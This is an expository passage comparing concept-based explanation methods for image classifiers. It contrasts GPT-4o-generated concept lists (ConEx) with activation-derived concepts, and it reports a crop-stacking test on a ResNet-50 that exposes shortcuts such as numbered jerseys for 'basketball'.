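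ConEx uses GPT-4o to generate its list of concepts, which saves labour, but the list can still miss concepts the network uses. GPT-4o's suggestions are based on what a golden retriever looks like rather than on what a particular network has learned about golden retrievers, so they are unlikely to include a watermark that happens to appear in many of the training images. The filter also checks how well the concepts cover the object, which favours features of the object over its surroundings.

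Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that ConEx leaves out spurious correlations. But if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, leaving out the snow would be a serious fault, because a faithful map should highlight it. An ordinary saliency map could reveal the snow even if nobody had suspected that the network relied on it. The good deletion scores suggest that such cases aren't typical of the networks and images in the study, but these are the cases where people most need an explanation.

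Methods that take their concepts from the network's activations, such as CRAFT, answer this objection better. Herdt and Otero Baguer also test whether the concepts they find are enough to make the network predict the class. They collect about 500 images that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly classified ones. They keep the activations that count in favour of the class, reduce them to four patterns, and find image crops that match each pattern. They then stack one crop per pattern into a new image and check how the network classifies it.

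A stricter version of the test used only crops that the network didn't assign to the class when shown alone. A ResNet-50 still gave the expected answer for 911 of 1,000 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", just two crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, were enough for a confidence of 0.87, even without a ball. A prepared list of concepts for "basketball" could easily have missed this shortcut, and a saliency map of a real game might have marked the players without showing that their jerseys mattered.

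The test has its own weaknesses. A stack of four crops doesn't look like an ordinary photograph, and a crop may contain more than the pattern it stands for. People also have to name the patterns, so "numbered jersey" is an interpretation that needs checking, for instance with jerseys that have no number. The method can also fail to separate similar classes. The stacked image for "Alaskan malamute" got a probability of 0.26 for that breed and 0.42 for "Siberian husky". When Herdt and Otero Baguer instead looked for patterns that distinguish the two breeds, the probability of "Alaskan malamute" rose to 0.81.
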